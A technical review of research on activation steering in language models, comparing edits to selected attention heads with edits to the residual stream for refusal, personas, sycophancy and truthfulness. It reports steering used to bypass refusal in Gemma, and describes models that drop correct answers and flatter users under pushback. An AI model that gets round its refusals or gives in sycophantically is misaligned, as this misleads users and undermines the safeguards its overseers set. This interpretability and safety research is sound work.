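The first term is the original content of the stream. The push usually makes the denominator larger, so this content shrinks. If $s$ is at right angles to $h$ and equally long, all of the original content shrinks to 71% of its normal size, including any information about the Colosseum's age. This would disturb other behaviour even if the steering vector were pure. Head edits have the same effect because they also end up in the stream, though a purer vector can reach the same target with a slightly shorter push. In the first two-axis example, (9, 0) and (9, 6) both move 9 units along the target axis, but their lengths are 9 and 10.8.

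The second term is the push, and each later head transforms it with its own matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ produces the shorter vectors that a head averages across positions. The experiments add $s$ at every position, so the average contains the same vector wherever the head attends. Only its size depends on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues call the result the head's steering value vector:

$$\text{svv}^i(s) = (s \odot \gamma)\, W^i_V W^O_i$$

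These vectors were interpreted by comparing each one with the model's vectors for words in its vocabulary. In Gemma, one attention head in layer 16 consistently turned the refusal vector into one that matched words related to "forbidden", whichever of three methods had produced the refusal vector. The decomposition produced meaningful words even where the steering vector itself matched only odd fragments.

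Head 6 in layer 17 of Gemma counteracted the other heads, with a strong negative effect on steering. Its steering value vector matched no coherent set of words, but with the sign reversed, it matched words about harm. The steering vector was therefore pushing this head towards the opposite of the intended concept. Cheng and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some concepts must share directions, so a single steering vector can't have the intended effect on every head.

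A head that opposes the edit offsets part of it, so the experimenter may need a larger α. Steering only a few chosen heads in one layer avoids the opposing heads in that layer, but heads in later layers still read the edited stream, and some may oppose the change.

### How much of the model does the target effect need?

Cheng and colleagues also measured which connections between components pass on the steering effect. They compared steered and unsteered runs and estimated how much restoring each connection's steered value would move the model's next token towards the steered choice. They did this across whole replies, skipping positions where both runs chose the same token. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of the effect. Random sets of connections twice as large as the smallest sufficient sets recovered less than 10%.

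But the push also reaches the other 90% of connections, which contribute little to refusal. Side effects could arise there, though the experiment doesn't show what else the push changes through them.

In Gemma and Llama, refusal vectors made by three different methods worked through nearly the same connections. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but each worked well through the connections found for the others. Much of any one vector is therefore probably unnecessary for refusal. This supports the aggregation hypothesis's claim that a residual-stream vector contains material the target behaviour doesn't need. Whether this material causes the damage, as the hypothesis also claims, remains an open question.

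### Attention scores and value paths

A steering vector can interfere with either of a head's two jobs, by changing its attention scores (where it looks) or its value path (what it carries over). Cheng and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment. At each token, they first ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights, then ran it with steering but forced it to use the stored weights. They did the same for the value path, and they also tried removing only the direct effect of the steering vector on values or on MLP layers:

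| What they blocked during steering | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.83% |
| All changes to the value path | 64.00% |
| Only the direct effect on values | 47.00% |
| Only the direct effect on MLP inputs | 45.17% |

Refusal steering works mainly by changing the information that attention heads carry between tokens, rather than which tokens they attend to. When steering was used to bypass refusal in Gemma, freezing the attention scores reduced the success rate from 0.80 to 0.74, while freezing the value path reduced it to 0.06. Steering in Llama and Qwen depended more on attention scores than it did in Gemma, but still far less than on values.

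This experiment measured only refusal, the target effect, so changes in attention may still cause side effects. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering damages reasoning and retrieval largely by moving attention away from a few tokens that the task depends on.

They studied query-space steering, which edits a head before it computes its attention scores. A head compares the query vector $q_i$ at the current position with the key vector $k_j$ at each position it can attend to. Adding a vector $\lambda r$ to the query changes the score for position $j$ by

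$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d'}}\,\langle r, k_j\rangle$$

where $d'$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The model then applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one. An equal change to every score leaves the weights as they were, so only differences between positions matter.

Small differences in how much steering shifts each token's attention score can have large effects because a long prompt has many unimportant tokens. Suppose a head gives the price in a word problem a score of 3 and gives 20 other tokens a score of 0. The price receives $e^3/(e^3 + 20)$, or about 50% of the attention. If steering raises only the other 20 scores, each by 1, the price's share falls to 27%.

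Luo and colleagues found that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. They measured how much attention these "focus tokens" lost when a power-seeking vector steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary tasks. If each head at each generated token counts as one case, the focus tokens lost at least 10% of their attention in 31% of cases and at least 25% in 10% of cases.

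The steered model's errors seem to come from not using the information in the question. On 100 school mathematics problems, 11% of its replies wrongly stated that the problem lacked information. For example, one problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and required the total with a tip of one fifth, but the model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the price was missing.

Luo and colleagues also found causal evidence. When they removed the parts of the vector that most strongly moved attention off the focus tokens, false claims of missing information fell to 1% and accuracy rose from 53% to 70%, while the power-seeking score fell only from 2.50 to 2.43. But when they tried to prevent all changes in attention, steering largely stopped working, which is unsurprising because query-space steering can only act through attention in the layer it edits.

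### Does rerouting affect other sites?

Luo and colleagues leave the residual stream to future work, because an edit there changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together. They do derive the case in which one vector shifts the whole input to an attention layer, at every position. If the shift becomes $r_q$ in the query and $r_k$ in the keys, then, before division by $\sqrt{d'}$, the new score is

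$$\langle q_i + r_q,\; k_j + r_k\rangle = \langle q_i, k_j\rangle + \langle q_i, r_k\rangle + \langle r_q, k_j\rangle + \langle r_q, r_k\rangle$$

The second and fourth terms on the right are the same for every position $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term caused problems in query-space steering by rerouting attention. A stream edit should be able to do the same, although the equation leaves out normalisation and position encoding.

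If an experimenter steers only the reply's tokens, as Izawa and colleagues do, the second term matters too, because only those tokens' keys shift. This can move attention between the question and the reply.

The head edits described earlier add a vector after each head has computed its attention weights, so they can't change where heads in that layer attend. But the vector then joins the residual stream, and every later layer uses it to form queries and keys. The same is true of steering the stream after attention. By this reasoning, editing heads instead of the stream protects later attention only if the heads' combined vector matches fewer of the key differences that later heads rely on.

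Steering attention heads can also disrupt unrelated behaviour when the edit is broad. Luo and colleagues applied ITI, an older method, to the outputs of all heads in all layers. Average accuracy on their mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.6%, close to the 14.0% they measured for steering the residual stream. They chose each method's strength to maximise the target behaviour, so they didn't compare the methods at equal control. Because ITI edited every head, the result also doesn't show what would happen with only three.

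The two studies can both be right, since residual steering may change refusal mainly through values and still harm arithmetic through attention scores. If so, freezing the scores during steering would keep most of the control over refusal and prevent much of the damage to arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues have the method to test this, but their frozen-attention experiment measured refusal and not mathematics.

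### Equal pushes with unequal costs

Even the direction of the off-target push isn't a complete guide to the damage, because a model doesn't use all directions equally. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that ordinary steering methods implicitly treat every push of the same length as equally costly. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along the directions $f$ of features other than the target. If δ is the change in the activation, then

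$$\text{damage} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f^\top \delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta$$

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations $h$ on reference text, as the average of $hh^\top$. A direction in which activations are often large gets a high penalty, on the assumption that the model uses it a lot.

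In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data points came from steering methods run at many strengths, and stronger steering both moves the activation further and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure of how far the activation has moved would therefore correlate strongly with accuracy, including one that treats all directions alike.

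A better test is whether accounting for the unevenness makes steering less harmful. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, COAST, with a rotation towards the target that ignores Σ. Across four models, the two methods' average accuracy differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and each method was ahead on two models. Activation space may well be uneven, but either the unevenness matters little for these refusal vectors or this estimate of Σ doesn't capture the unevenness that matters.

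The formula also applies to head edits, where δ is $\alpha u_S$. Suppose the two-axis example has a third axis that the model uses heavily, where a given push has 16 times the off-target effect it would have on axis 2. The full residual vector's push of (9, 6, 0) has an off-target effect of 6² = 36. A head edit that adds (9, 0, 2) has an off-target effect of 16 × 2² = 64, even though its off-target push is only a third as long.

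## Does steering a few attention heads beat steering the residual stream in direct tests?

Two studies steered both selected attention heads and the residual stream towards the same behaviour, and steering the heads worked better in most tests. A third study steered each layer's whole attention output without selecting heads, and this worked worse than steering the other sites. Adding a vector to the residual stream can reproduce a fixed edit to one layer's heads, so these experiments mostly test ways of finding a good vector.

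### Finding the layer

To find a layer, Izawa and colleagues first took each trait's steering vector from the residual stream at every depth and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of depths. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction drifted through the early layers, turned sharply when layer 20 added its attention output, and stayed almost constant after that. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the sharp turn came at layer 14.

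A turn like this might occur at that depth with any text. To check, the researchers averaged activations over replies to 1,000 general questions and computed the same similarities. Llama's ordinary activations showed no such turn at layer 14. Qwen's faintly resembled the trait pattern, but their sharpest changes came at other layers.

A layer can also change the vector's direction without much influence on the reply. They therefore steered each attention and MLP output in turn on neutral prompts, at α = 2.5. Steering MLP outputs had little effect. Steering attention outputs had the strongest effect at the layers they had already found, except for hallucination in Qwen, where layer 19 worked best.

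### Scoring the heads

Within the chosen layer, each head received a contribution score, which measures how far the head's own vector agrees with the vector for the layer's whole attention output:

$$s_i = \big\langle\, v(o_i)\,W^O_i,\; v(\text{Attn}(h_\ell)) \,\big\rangle$$

The heads' vectors add up to the layer's vector, so each head's score is its share of the layer vector's squared length. A head whose vector points against the layer's vector gets a negative score. Calculating the scores takes little compute because it needs only the activations that produced the steering vector.

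In the two-axis example from the previous section, head A contributed (3, 0) and head B contributed (0.5, 1), where the first number is humour and the second is precision about dates. Their sum is (3.5, 1). Head A scores 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 and head B scores 0.5 × 3.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.75, so head A accounts for 79% of the total. But 1 of head B's 2.75 points comes from precision about dates. A head's score rises when it matches any part of the layer's vector, including parts unrelated to humour. If the playful examples were also wordier, the score can't be used to distinguish a head that adds humour from one that adds wordiness.

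The score is also biased towards heads with large outputs. Izawa and colleagues repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which does not depend on output size, and found the same heads at the top.

In Qwen, these were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20, and in Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14. In each model, the same three heads ranked highest for every trait, although the later experiments on hallucination in Qwen used heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. Anyone repeating the work will need to check the numbering in the code, because the list of selected and opposing heads for Llama includes both head 0 and head 32, although a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 heads.

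Izawa and colleagues call these heads Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them at α = 7.5 raised the trait scores. Heads with higher contribution scores tended to have more effect, but the most effective head varied by trait.

### Removing the heads

Steering these heads can produce a trait. To test whether the model itself relies on them, Izawa and colleagues told Qwen to adopt each persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero at every token of the prompt and the reply. They removed heads cumulatively, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19, and finally in layers 24 and 18.

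Trait scores fell sharply over the first three layers and barely any further over the last two. Removing randomly chosen heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed steady throughout, and IFEval scores held up through the removals in layers 20 and 15. Results for Llama were similar.

This is good evidence that the model uses these heads to act out a persona and doesn't need them for multiple-choice knowledge. It doesn't show that three heads alone account for the persona, since the sharp fall came from removing heads in three different layers. It also doesn't show that steering the heads at a high α is harmless, because that adds a contribution far larger than the model would normally produce, whereas setting an output to zero only removes one.

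### The comparison of five sites

The main experiment compared steering at the two stream sites, the whole attention output, the three selected heads, and those heads plus the opposing ones. Izawa and colleagues tested each of the six traits in two ways, adding the vector under a neutral prompt and subtracting it under a persona prompt, which made 12 tests per model. They generated 200 replies per trait and averaged the results over five runs.

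Steering the selected heads gave the best trade-off score, with a coherence floor of 80, in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For amplified humour on Qwen, steering the heads scored 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the stream after attention, 28.9 for the whole attention output and 17.8 for the stream after the MLP layer. Among replies that stayed coherent, steering the heads could therefore make the assistant about twice as funny as steering the stream could.

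Humour is one of the best cases for heads, though. Averaging the lower-envelope scores over the six traits gives a better idea of the usual advantage. For suppression, a higher score means that less of the trait remains:

| Site | Qwen, amplify | Qwen, suppress | Llama, amplify | Llama, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after MLP | 24 | 72 | 25 | 49 |
| Stream after attention | 29 | 79 | 31 | 63 |
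| Whole attention output | 31 | 76 | 25 | 71 |
| Selected heads | 39 | 88 | 36 | 92 |
| Selected and opposing heads | 28 | 77 | 18 | 61 |

The clearest result came from suppressing traits on Llama, where steering the heads scored 89.2 for removing hallucination, against 41.8 for steering the stream after attention. The gaps for malice and sycophancy were nearly as wide. This is strong support for steering heads to tone down a persona that a prompt has induced.

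The results for amplification are less convincing. On Llama, the heads' average advantage over the stream after attention comes almost entirely from humour. Without it, the averages are 34 for the heads and 33 for the stream. Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence for either site because nearly every site did badly or nearly every site did well. No site had a lower-envelope score above about 6 out of 100 for amplifying malice in either model, while amplifying the "passionate" trait in Qwen was easy almost everywhere, with 92.8 for the heads and 92.2 for the stream after attention.

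### Where the heads lost

On Llama, steering the heads lost only when amplifying malice, sycophancy and hallucination, which Izawa and colleagues group as safety-related traits. Steering the residual stream after attention came first for each, and steering the heads came second. For hallucination, the scores were 56.3 and 38.5. Under the lower-envelope version of the score, the heads lead for malice and sycophancy, so the stream beats them under both versions only for hallucination, the trait that overlaps with the coherence score.

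The benchmarks also showed exceptions. Steering heads kept MMLU, perplexity and IFEval closest to normal when suppressing a trait, but steering at the residual stream sites sometimes did less damage to MMLU and IFEval when amplifying one. The main text limits this exception to safety-related traits, but the captions to the full results describe it as the general pattern for amplification.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful replies depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following. This overlap could explain the results for safety-related traits, but not the losses on humour. The differences may also be tiny, since MMLU hardly changed even when steering the residual stream had made the text nonsensical.

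The three-head pattern fits larger models less well. In gemma-3-12b-it, steering the attention output amplified traits strongly at six middle layers. The contribution score picked out heads 7 and 8 of layer 24 but missed head 2, which also worked well when steered. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its MLP weights for each token, layers 27, 32 and 39 all had strong effects. The best layer varied with the trait, and the scores only partly matched the effects of steering.

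Izawa and colleagues think larger models may spread a capability over more layers because they have room to do so. The researchers report layer and head tests for these two models but no comparison of the five sites, so the evidence that steering heads beats steering the residual stream comes from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Holding firm when a user objects

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared steering sites on a different behaviour, with smaller models and a different kind of vector. They studied what happens when a user doubts a correct answer. One model correctly answered that Tyrannosaurus lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user said that this didn't sound right, the model apologised and switched to Stegosaurus.

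They put questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common mistakes, to Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and then challenged every answer. Their main measure is the share of correct answers that a model gives up:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{correct first answers that become incorrect}}{\text{correct first answers}}$$

Instead of difference-in-means, they trained a linear probe at each site to separate sycophantic replies from steadfast ones, and used the probe's weights $w$ as the steering direction:

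$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Dividing $w$ by its length leaves only its direction. The scaling factor σ is usually the standard deviation of the activations at the steered site. The head edit steered the heads with the highest probe accuracy across the whole model.

If probe accuracy predicted control, the stream should have won. Its probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15 of Gemma, and the best MLP probe reached 97.3%. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, did well. But the results of steering favoured the heads:

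| Condition | Gemma: first answer correct | Gemma: correct after challenge | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Llama: first answer correct | Llama: correct after challenge | Llama: sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Prompt to be truthful | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Random vectors in heads | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
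| MLP output | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| Selected heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

Nearly all of these percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the right size, steering heads in Llama cut the number of abandoned answers from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84, which is unlikely to be chance. In Gemma, the number fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be chance.

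The gain in Gemma's accuracy after the challenge is larger, but most of it came from correcting mistakes rather than resisting pressure. On the same assumption, the steered model gave 88 correct second answers and the unsteered model gave 70. Of the 18 extra correct answers, 8 were correct from the start and 10 were corrected after the challenge. Correcting mistakes is useful, but it isn't the behaviour the researchers set out to steer. In Llama, the whole gain came from correct answers that the model kept.

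On Llama, adding random vectors to the heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 51.7% to 42.7%, slightly further than steering the stream with its trained direction. The stream's result may therefore reflect only the disturbance to the model. Steering the heads lowered Llama's rate by much more than the random vectors did. On Gemma, however, random vectors raised the rate by 4.4 points, so the 6.3-point drop from steering the heads isn't far outside the noise.

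Prompting also did well. On Llama, its accuracy after the challenge was within about two questions of that from steering heads, and it improved first answers too. Steering heads had a clearer advantage on the sycophancy rate, which was 25.0% on Llama, compared with 37.5% for prompting.

### Does the sycophancy result hold up?

Genadi and colleagues repeated the head edit on a different split of TruthfulQA, with a different judge model and the settings they had already chosen. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 36.0% to 45.7% on Gemma, a gain close to the original. On Llama it rose only from 36.0% to 39.6%, less than a third of the original gain. Their table labels these figures as sycophancy rates, but they make sense only as accuracies. Llama had given the stronger result in the main test, so the size of the advantage is less certain than it appears from the main table.

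They also tried the edit on questions from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science questions. Sycophancy rates fell in all four tests, by 0.9 to 7.6 points. This shows that the head edit transfers to these questions, but the tests didn't compare it with steering the residual stream.

To explain why steering heads works, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. As the model wrote its second answer, the high-accuracy heads attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's apology, while the others spread their attention over the whole conversation. This fits the idea that the high-accuracy heads pass information about the user's doubt into the reply. But the suggestion that steering works by reducing attention to the objection needs care, because editing a head's output can change attention only in later layers.

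In one published example, the steered model still told the user they were "absolutely correct to question me" and apologised, then repeated the correct answer about Tyrannosaurus. The edit did not remove the flattery, so an operator who wanted a less servile tone would need another vector.

Another result suggests that steering heads can affect closely related behaviours separately. Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma's heads with a direction from earlier work on truthfulness. It improved the accuracy of both answers but did little to stop the model from giving in, while the sycophancy direction did the opposite. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 within the heads and shared about a third of their top 32 heads. The test covered only heads, so it is unknown whether directions in the residual stream would separate the behaviours as well.

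### A retrieval test that favoured other sites

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The documents may contain the answer, lack it or contradict each other. In the last two cases, the model should refuse or report the conflict, but many models answer anyway.

The study mostly uses a classifier to detect these situations, but an appendix tests steering. Huq and colleagues computed one difference-in-means vector for refusing and another for reporting a conflict. They added each vector at α = 1 to the residual stream, the MLP output or the whole attention output, and tried every layer. They started with 16 models of 90 million to 32 billion parameters but excluded two from the analysis because they answered every question whatever the experimenters did.

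The gains came mainly from steering the MLP output. Steering attention was generally weaker and less consistent across models. The residual stream gave the most accurate classifiers for most models, but steering it wasn't the most effective. The sycophancy study also found that the best place to detect a behaviour differed from the best place to change it.

This result suggests that attention is not always the right place to steer. MLP outputs had the most effect on refusals and reports of conflict here, although Izawa and colleagues found that they had little effect on personas. This may be because attention gathers the documents' contents and MLP layers then turn them into a decision, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

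The result from Huq and colleagues is weak evidence against selecting heads, because they didn't select any. In the persona experiments too, steering attention was no better on average than steering the residual stream until the experimenters selected three heads. The damage ITI did to arithmetic fits the same pattern, since that test edited every head.

Newer methods start by selecting which heads to steer. *IDEEA* (2026) steers only the heads whose probes separate the behaviour well, on the grounds that many heads have probes no better than chance and steering them adds noise. *LocUS* (2026) chooses a small set of heads, then steers each one only along directions that match words related to the target. Their reasoning is about informative versus uninformative heads, so it doesn't settle whether a good head edit beats a good residual stream edit.

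### Were the comparisons fair?

The three studies gave the sites different opportunities:

| | Izawa and colleagues | Genadi and colleagues | Huq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Difference-in-means | Probe weights | Difference-in-means |
| Layers | One layer for all sites | Single layers for the stream, any layer for heads | Every layer in turn |
| Strengths | 11 for broad sites, 13 for heads | A range, chosen separately for each site | One |
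| Head selection | Contribution score | Probe accuracy | None |
| Side effects tested | Coherence, MMLU, perplexity, IFEval | Accuracy of first answers | None reported for steering |

Izawa and colleagues steered every site at the layer where steering the attention output had worked best, which may have put the residual stream at a disadvantage. Their earlier experiments had used the layers that Chen and colleagues recommended for the stream in *Persona Vectors*. For Llama, that was layer 16, but the comparison of sites used layer 14. The stream might have done better at layer 16, so the choice of layer could explain part of the gap on Llama. It doesn't explain the large humour result in Qwen, where both ways of choosing a layer led to layer 20 for most traits.

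In the sycophancy study, the head edit could use heads from several layers. It changed a narrower set of components than the stream edit but may have covered more layers, so the result could reflect the number of layers as much as the choice of heads.

Trade-off curves largely deal with the problem of vector size. Izawa and colleagues tested strengths up to 10 for the broad sites and up to 14 for heads, and went higher whenever a trait hadn't reached its peak. The two extra strengths for heads could raise their score slightly, but hardly from 30 to 60.

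Huq and colleagues tested only one steering strength, which is a much bigger weakness. At α = 1, the push is as large as the gap between the two groups. That gap is usually smaller in one layer's attention output than in the residual stream, so attention probably received a weaker push. The MLP output had the same disadvantage and still performed best, so the size of the push can't fully explain the results.

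**Tuning.** The heads had an advantage in both studies that favoured them, because the researchers used only the useful parts of the heads' vector but applied the full vector to the stream. Genadi and colleagues also searched over combinations of strength and number of heads, and the smaller gain on their second split suggests that some of the original advantage came from this search. A fairer comparison would use a stream vector selected in a similar way and applied at the layer where it works best.

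None of the three studies tested refusal under jailbreaks, where steering did some of its worst damage in Goyal and Daumé's experiments. Huq and colleagues used 40 examples that called for a refusal and 40 that called for reporting a conflict, but no answerable questions. A vector that made a model refuse everything would have scored well on half the test, and its refusals of answerable questions would have gone undetected. Genadi and colleagues showed that steering hardly changed the accuracy of first answers, but they acknowledge that they did not test style or other safety-related behaviour.

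Izawa and colleagues tested more widely than the others, but they scored only the trait that each vector was meant to change. Their own findings make changes in the other traits the most likely side effect, because the same three heads carry humour, sycophancy, malice and the rest. Each head has room for many directions, so the traits may be separate within it, but steering one of six personas through a shared head could easily disturb the other five. A vector that made the assistant funnier may also have made it more flattering, and the experiments would not have detected this.

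## Does it matter which heads are chosen?

Ranking heads is useful only if steering the top-ranked ones works better than both steering the same number of random heads and steering all heads a little. In some experiments, the ranked heads worked much better. In others, random heads or the full set worked just as well.

### Ranking heads with probes

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) presented ITI, an early head-steering method, to make LLaMA-7B answer TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. They paired each question with true and false answers, ran the model on the pairs, and recorded every head's output at the last token. They then trained a linear probe on each head's outputs to tell true answers from false ones. On held-out pairs, many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

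ITI steers only the heads with the most accurate probes. After trying a range of settings, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads, under 5% of the model's 1,024, and α = 15, where α is the steering strength in standard deviations of a head's output along the steering direction. They compared several directions, including the probe's weights, and the difference-in-means worked best. Genadi and colleagues later used the same update against sycophancy, so their α is in the same units.

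They scored truthfulness and informativeness separately because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer. The informative percentages in this table are their combined score divided by the truthful score. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Truthful, unsteered | Truthful, steered | Informative, unsteered | Informative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
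| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 49.1 | 97 | 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 66.6 | 99 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 88.6 | 93 | 84 |

Truthfulness rose in all three models, but two of them became noticeably less informative. Raising α made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often, and its combined score rose and then fell. Putting example answers in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5, compared with 43.5 for ITI and 51.4 for both together.

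Li and colleagues also tried steering every head. The combined score was 42.3 for the selected heads and 35.4 for all heads, each at its own best strength. But the all-heads edit disturbed the model less. Its KL divergence, which measures how far next-token probabilities move from normal, was 0.08, against 0.27 for the selected heads. The two edits were therefore at different points on their trade-off curves, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that selection matters, although it is often taken as proof. The comparison also had no randomly chosen heads, so it can't show whether the probes picked the right ones.

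### Why an accurate probe can pick the wrong head

A probe measures what can be read from a head's result, but steering depends on how the rest of the model uses that result, so a probe can be perfectly accurate on a head where steering has no effect. Suppose a head's result has two numbers. The first is +1 when an answer is true and −1 when it is false, and the second is unrelated to truth. If later layers respond only to what the second number adds to the residual stream, the probe will be 100% accurate, but changing the first number won't affect the model's output.

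Another problem is that ITI's probes use activations from the end of a finished answer, so a head could carry a signal that the answer was false without having helped choose the answer's words.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a replication of ITI on judgements about social norms. The best head probe in a Llama model was 78.5% accurate on validation data, but steering the selected heads produced no gain. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiments on the residual stream described earlier, the most accurate probe did not give the most effective direction.

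Steering probe-selected heads can also work on one task and backfire on another in the same model. When *LocUS* compared steering methods on DeepSeek-7B, ITI cut the rate of positive film reviews by 69% but raised toxicity by 38%.

### Ranking heads by patching

A more direct approach is to change each head and see whether the reply changes. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, developed a way to do this for long replies, where no single word shows whether the behaviour is present. For poetry, the procedure runs as follows:

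1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "What is truth?" with an instruction to respond in prose or in verse.
2. Record the model's own reply to each prompt, up to about 128 tokens.
3. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with the output it had on the verse prompt.
4. Compute the probability that the patched model assigns to each of the two recorded replies.
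5. Repeat for every head and rank the heads by the result.

The score for a head is its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = \log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a whole reply $r$ given a prompt $p$, and the arrow means replacing the head's output $z$. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a head that makes every line slightly more like verse can score well.

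In an invented example, the unpatched model gives the verse reply a log-probability of −150 and the prose reply −90, a difference of −60. Patching head A changes these to −140 and −95, for a score of −45. Patching head B changes them to −149 and −91, for a score of −58. Head A ranks higher because it moves the model 15 points towards verse, while head B moves it 2. Subtracting the unpatched −60 from both scores would not change the order.

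Patching one head at a time is slow, because a model with 1,024 heads needs more than a thousand patched runs for every pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score rises as each number in that output increases:

$$\Delta\text{IE} \approx \nabla_z \log\frac{\pi(r_{\text{verse}})}{\pi(r_{\text{prose}})} \cdot (z_{\text{verse}} - z_{\text{prose}})$$

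The published formula subtracts the two outputs in the opposite order, which would reverse the ranking, so it is probably a misprint. The estimate is a linear approximation of the model's response and is least accurate in the first and last layers. *HydraHead* (2026), which also ranks heads by patching, describes the approximation as good enough for ranking but not for measuring the size of an effect.

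The third variant is a knockout, which sets the head's output to zero and needs no verse prompt.

### How much did the ranking help?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the rankings on SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. The tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku that the user said they loved, and answer in verse. They compared five ways of choosing heads, three ways of steering them, 12 fractions of heads from 1% to 100%, and 10 strengths, for a total of 16,200 settings across the three models and three tasks.

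A judge model scored each reply for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. A reply counted as a success only if it got top marks on all three, so an incoherent poem would fail.

The overall averages are published. The averages for each steering method below come from the results for individual models and tasks:

| How the heads were chosen | Difference-in-means | Mean steering | Trained edit (ReFT) | Overall |
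|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Mean steering overwrites a head's output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts. ReFT (representation fine-tuning) learns a small edit to the head from examples of the desired reply.

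Attribution patching did as well as full patching, so there is little reason to use the slower full patching here. Patching beat probes most clearly with difference-in-means. The two nearly tied with mean steering, although probes did much better for verse in Qwen, at 0.45 against 0.20.

These averages include many settings that no one would use, because very weak and very strong edits both tend to fail. They also include settings that steer all heads, where the five rankings select the same heads. The averages therefore show how easy it is to find a working setting with each ranking, but they understate how much the ranking matters when few heads are steered.

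With well-chosen settings, the success rates were far higher. Steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every combination of model and task except refusal in SOLAR. But the researchers used the same 50 prompt pairs to rank the heads, build the vectors and measure success, so these figures are biased upward.

The poor overall result for knockouts has at least two possible explanations. A head that helps write verse may do very little during a prose reply, so setting it to zero there would reveal nothing. Backup heads can also hide a head's role, as *HydraHead* notes.

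### When random heads, or all heads, are enough

On the haiku task, steering a random 3% of heads succeeded 100% of the time. This result may reflect the task more than sycophancy, because every pair of prompts differed only in whether the user loved or hated the haiku. The vector therefore needed only to make the model respond as if the user disliked the poem.

Steering all heads also worked well. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector to every head at α = 1, the results on some models and tasks matched those from steering only the selected heads at a higher strength. Steering all heads remained workable on new prompts, although it sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant.

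The MMLU results weaken the case for narrow edits. Among the patching and knockout variants, those that found the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to reduce MMLU accuracy most. Steering every head at α = 1 often succeeded with very little loss of accuracy.

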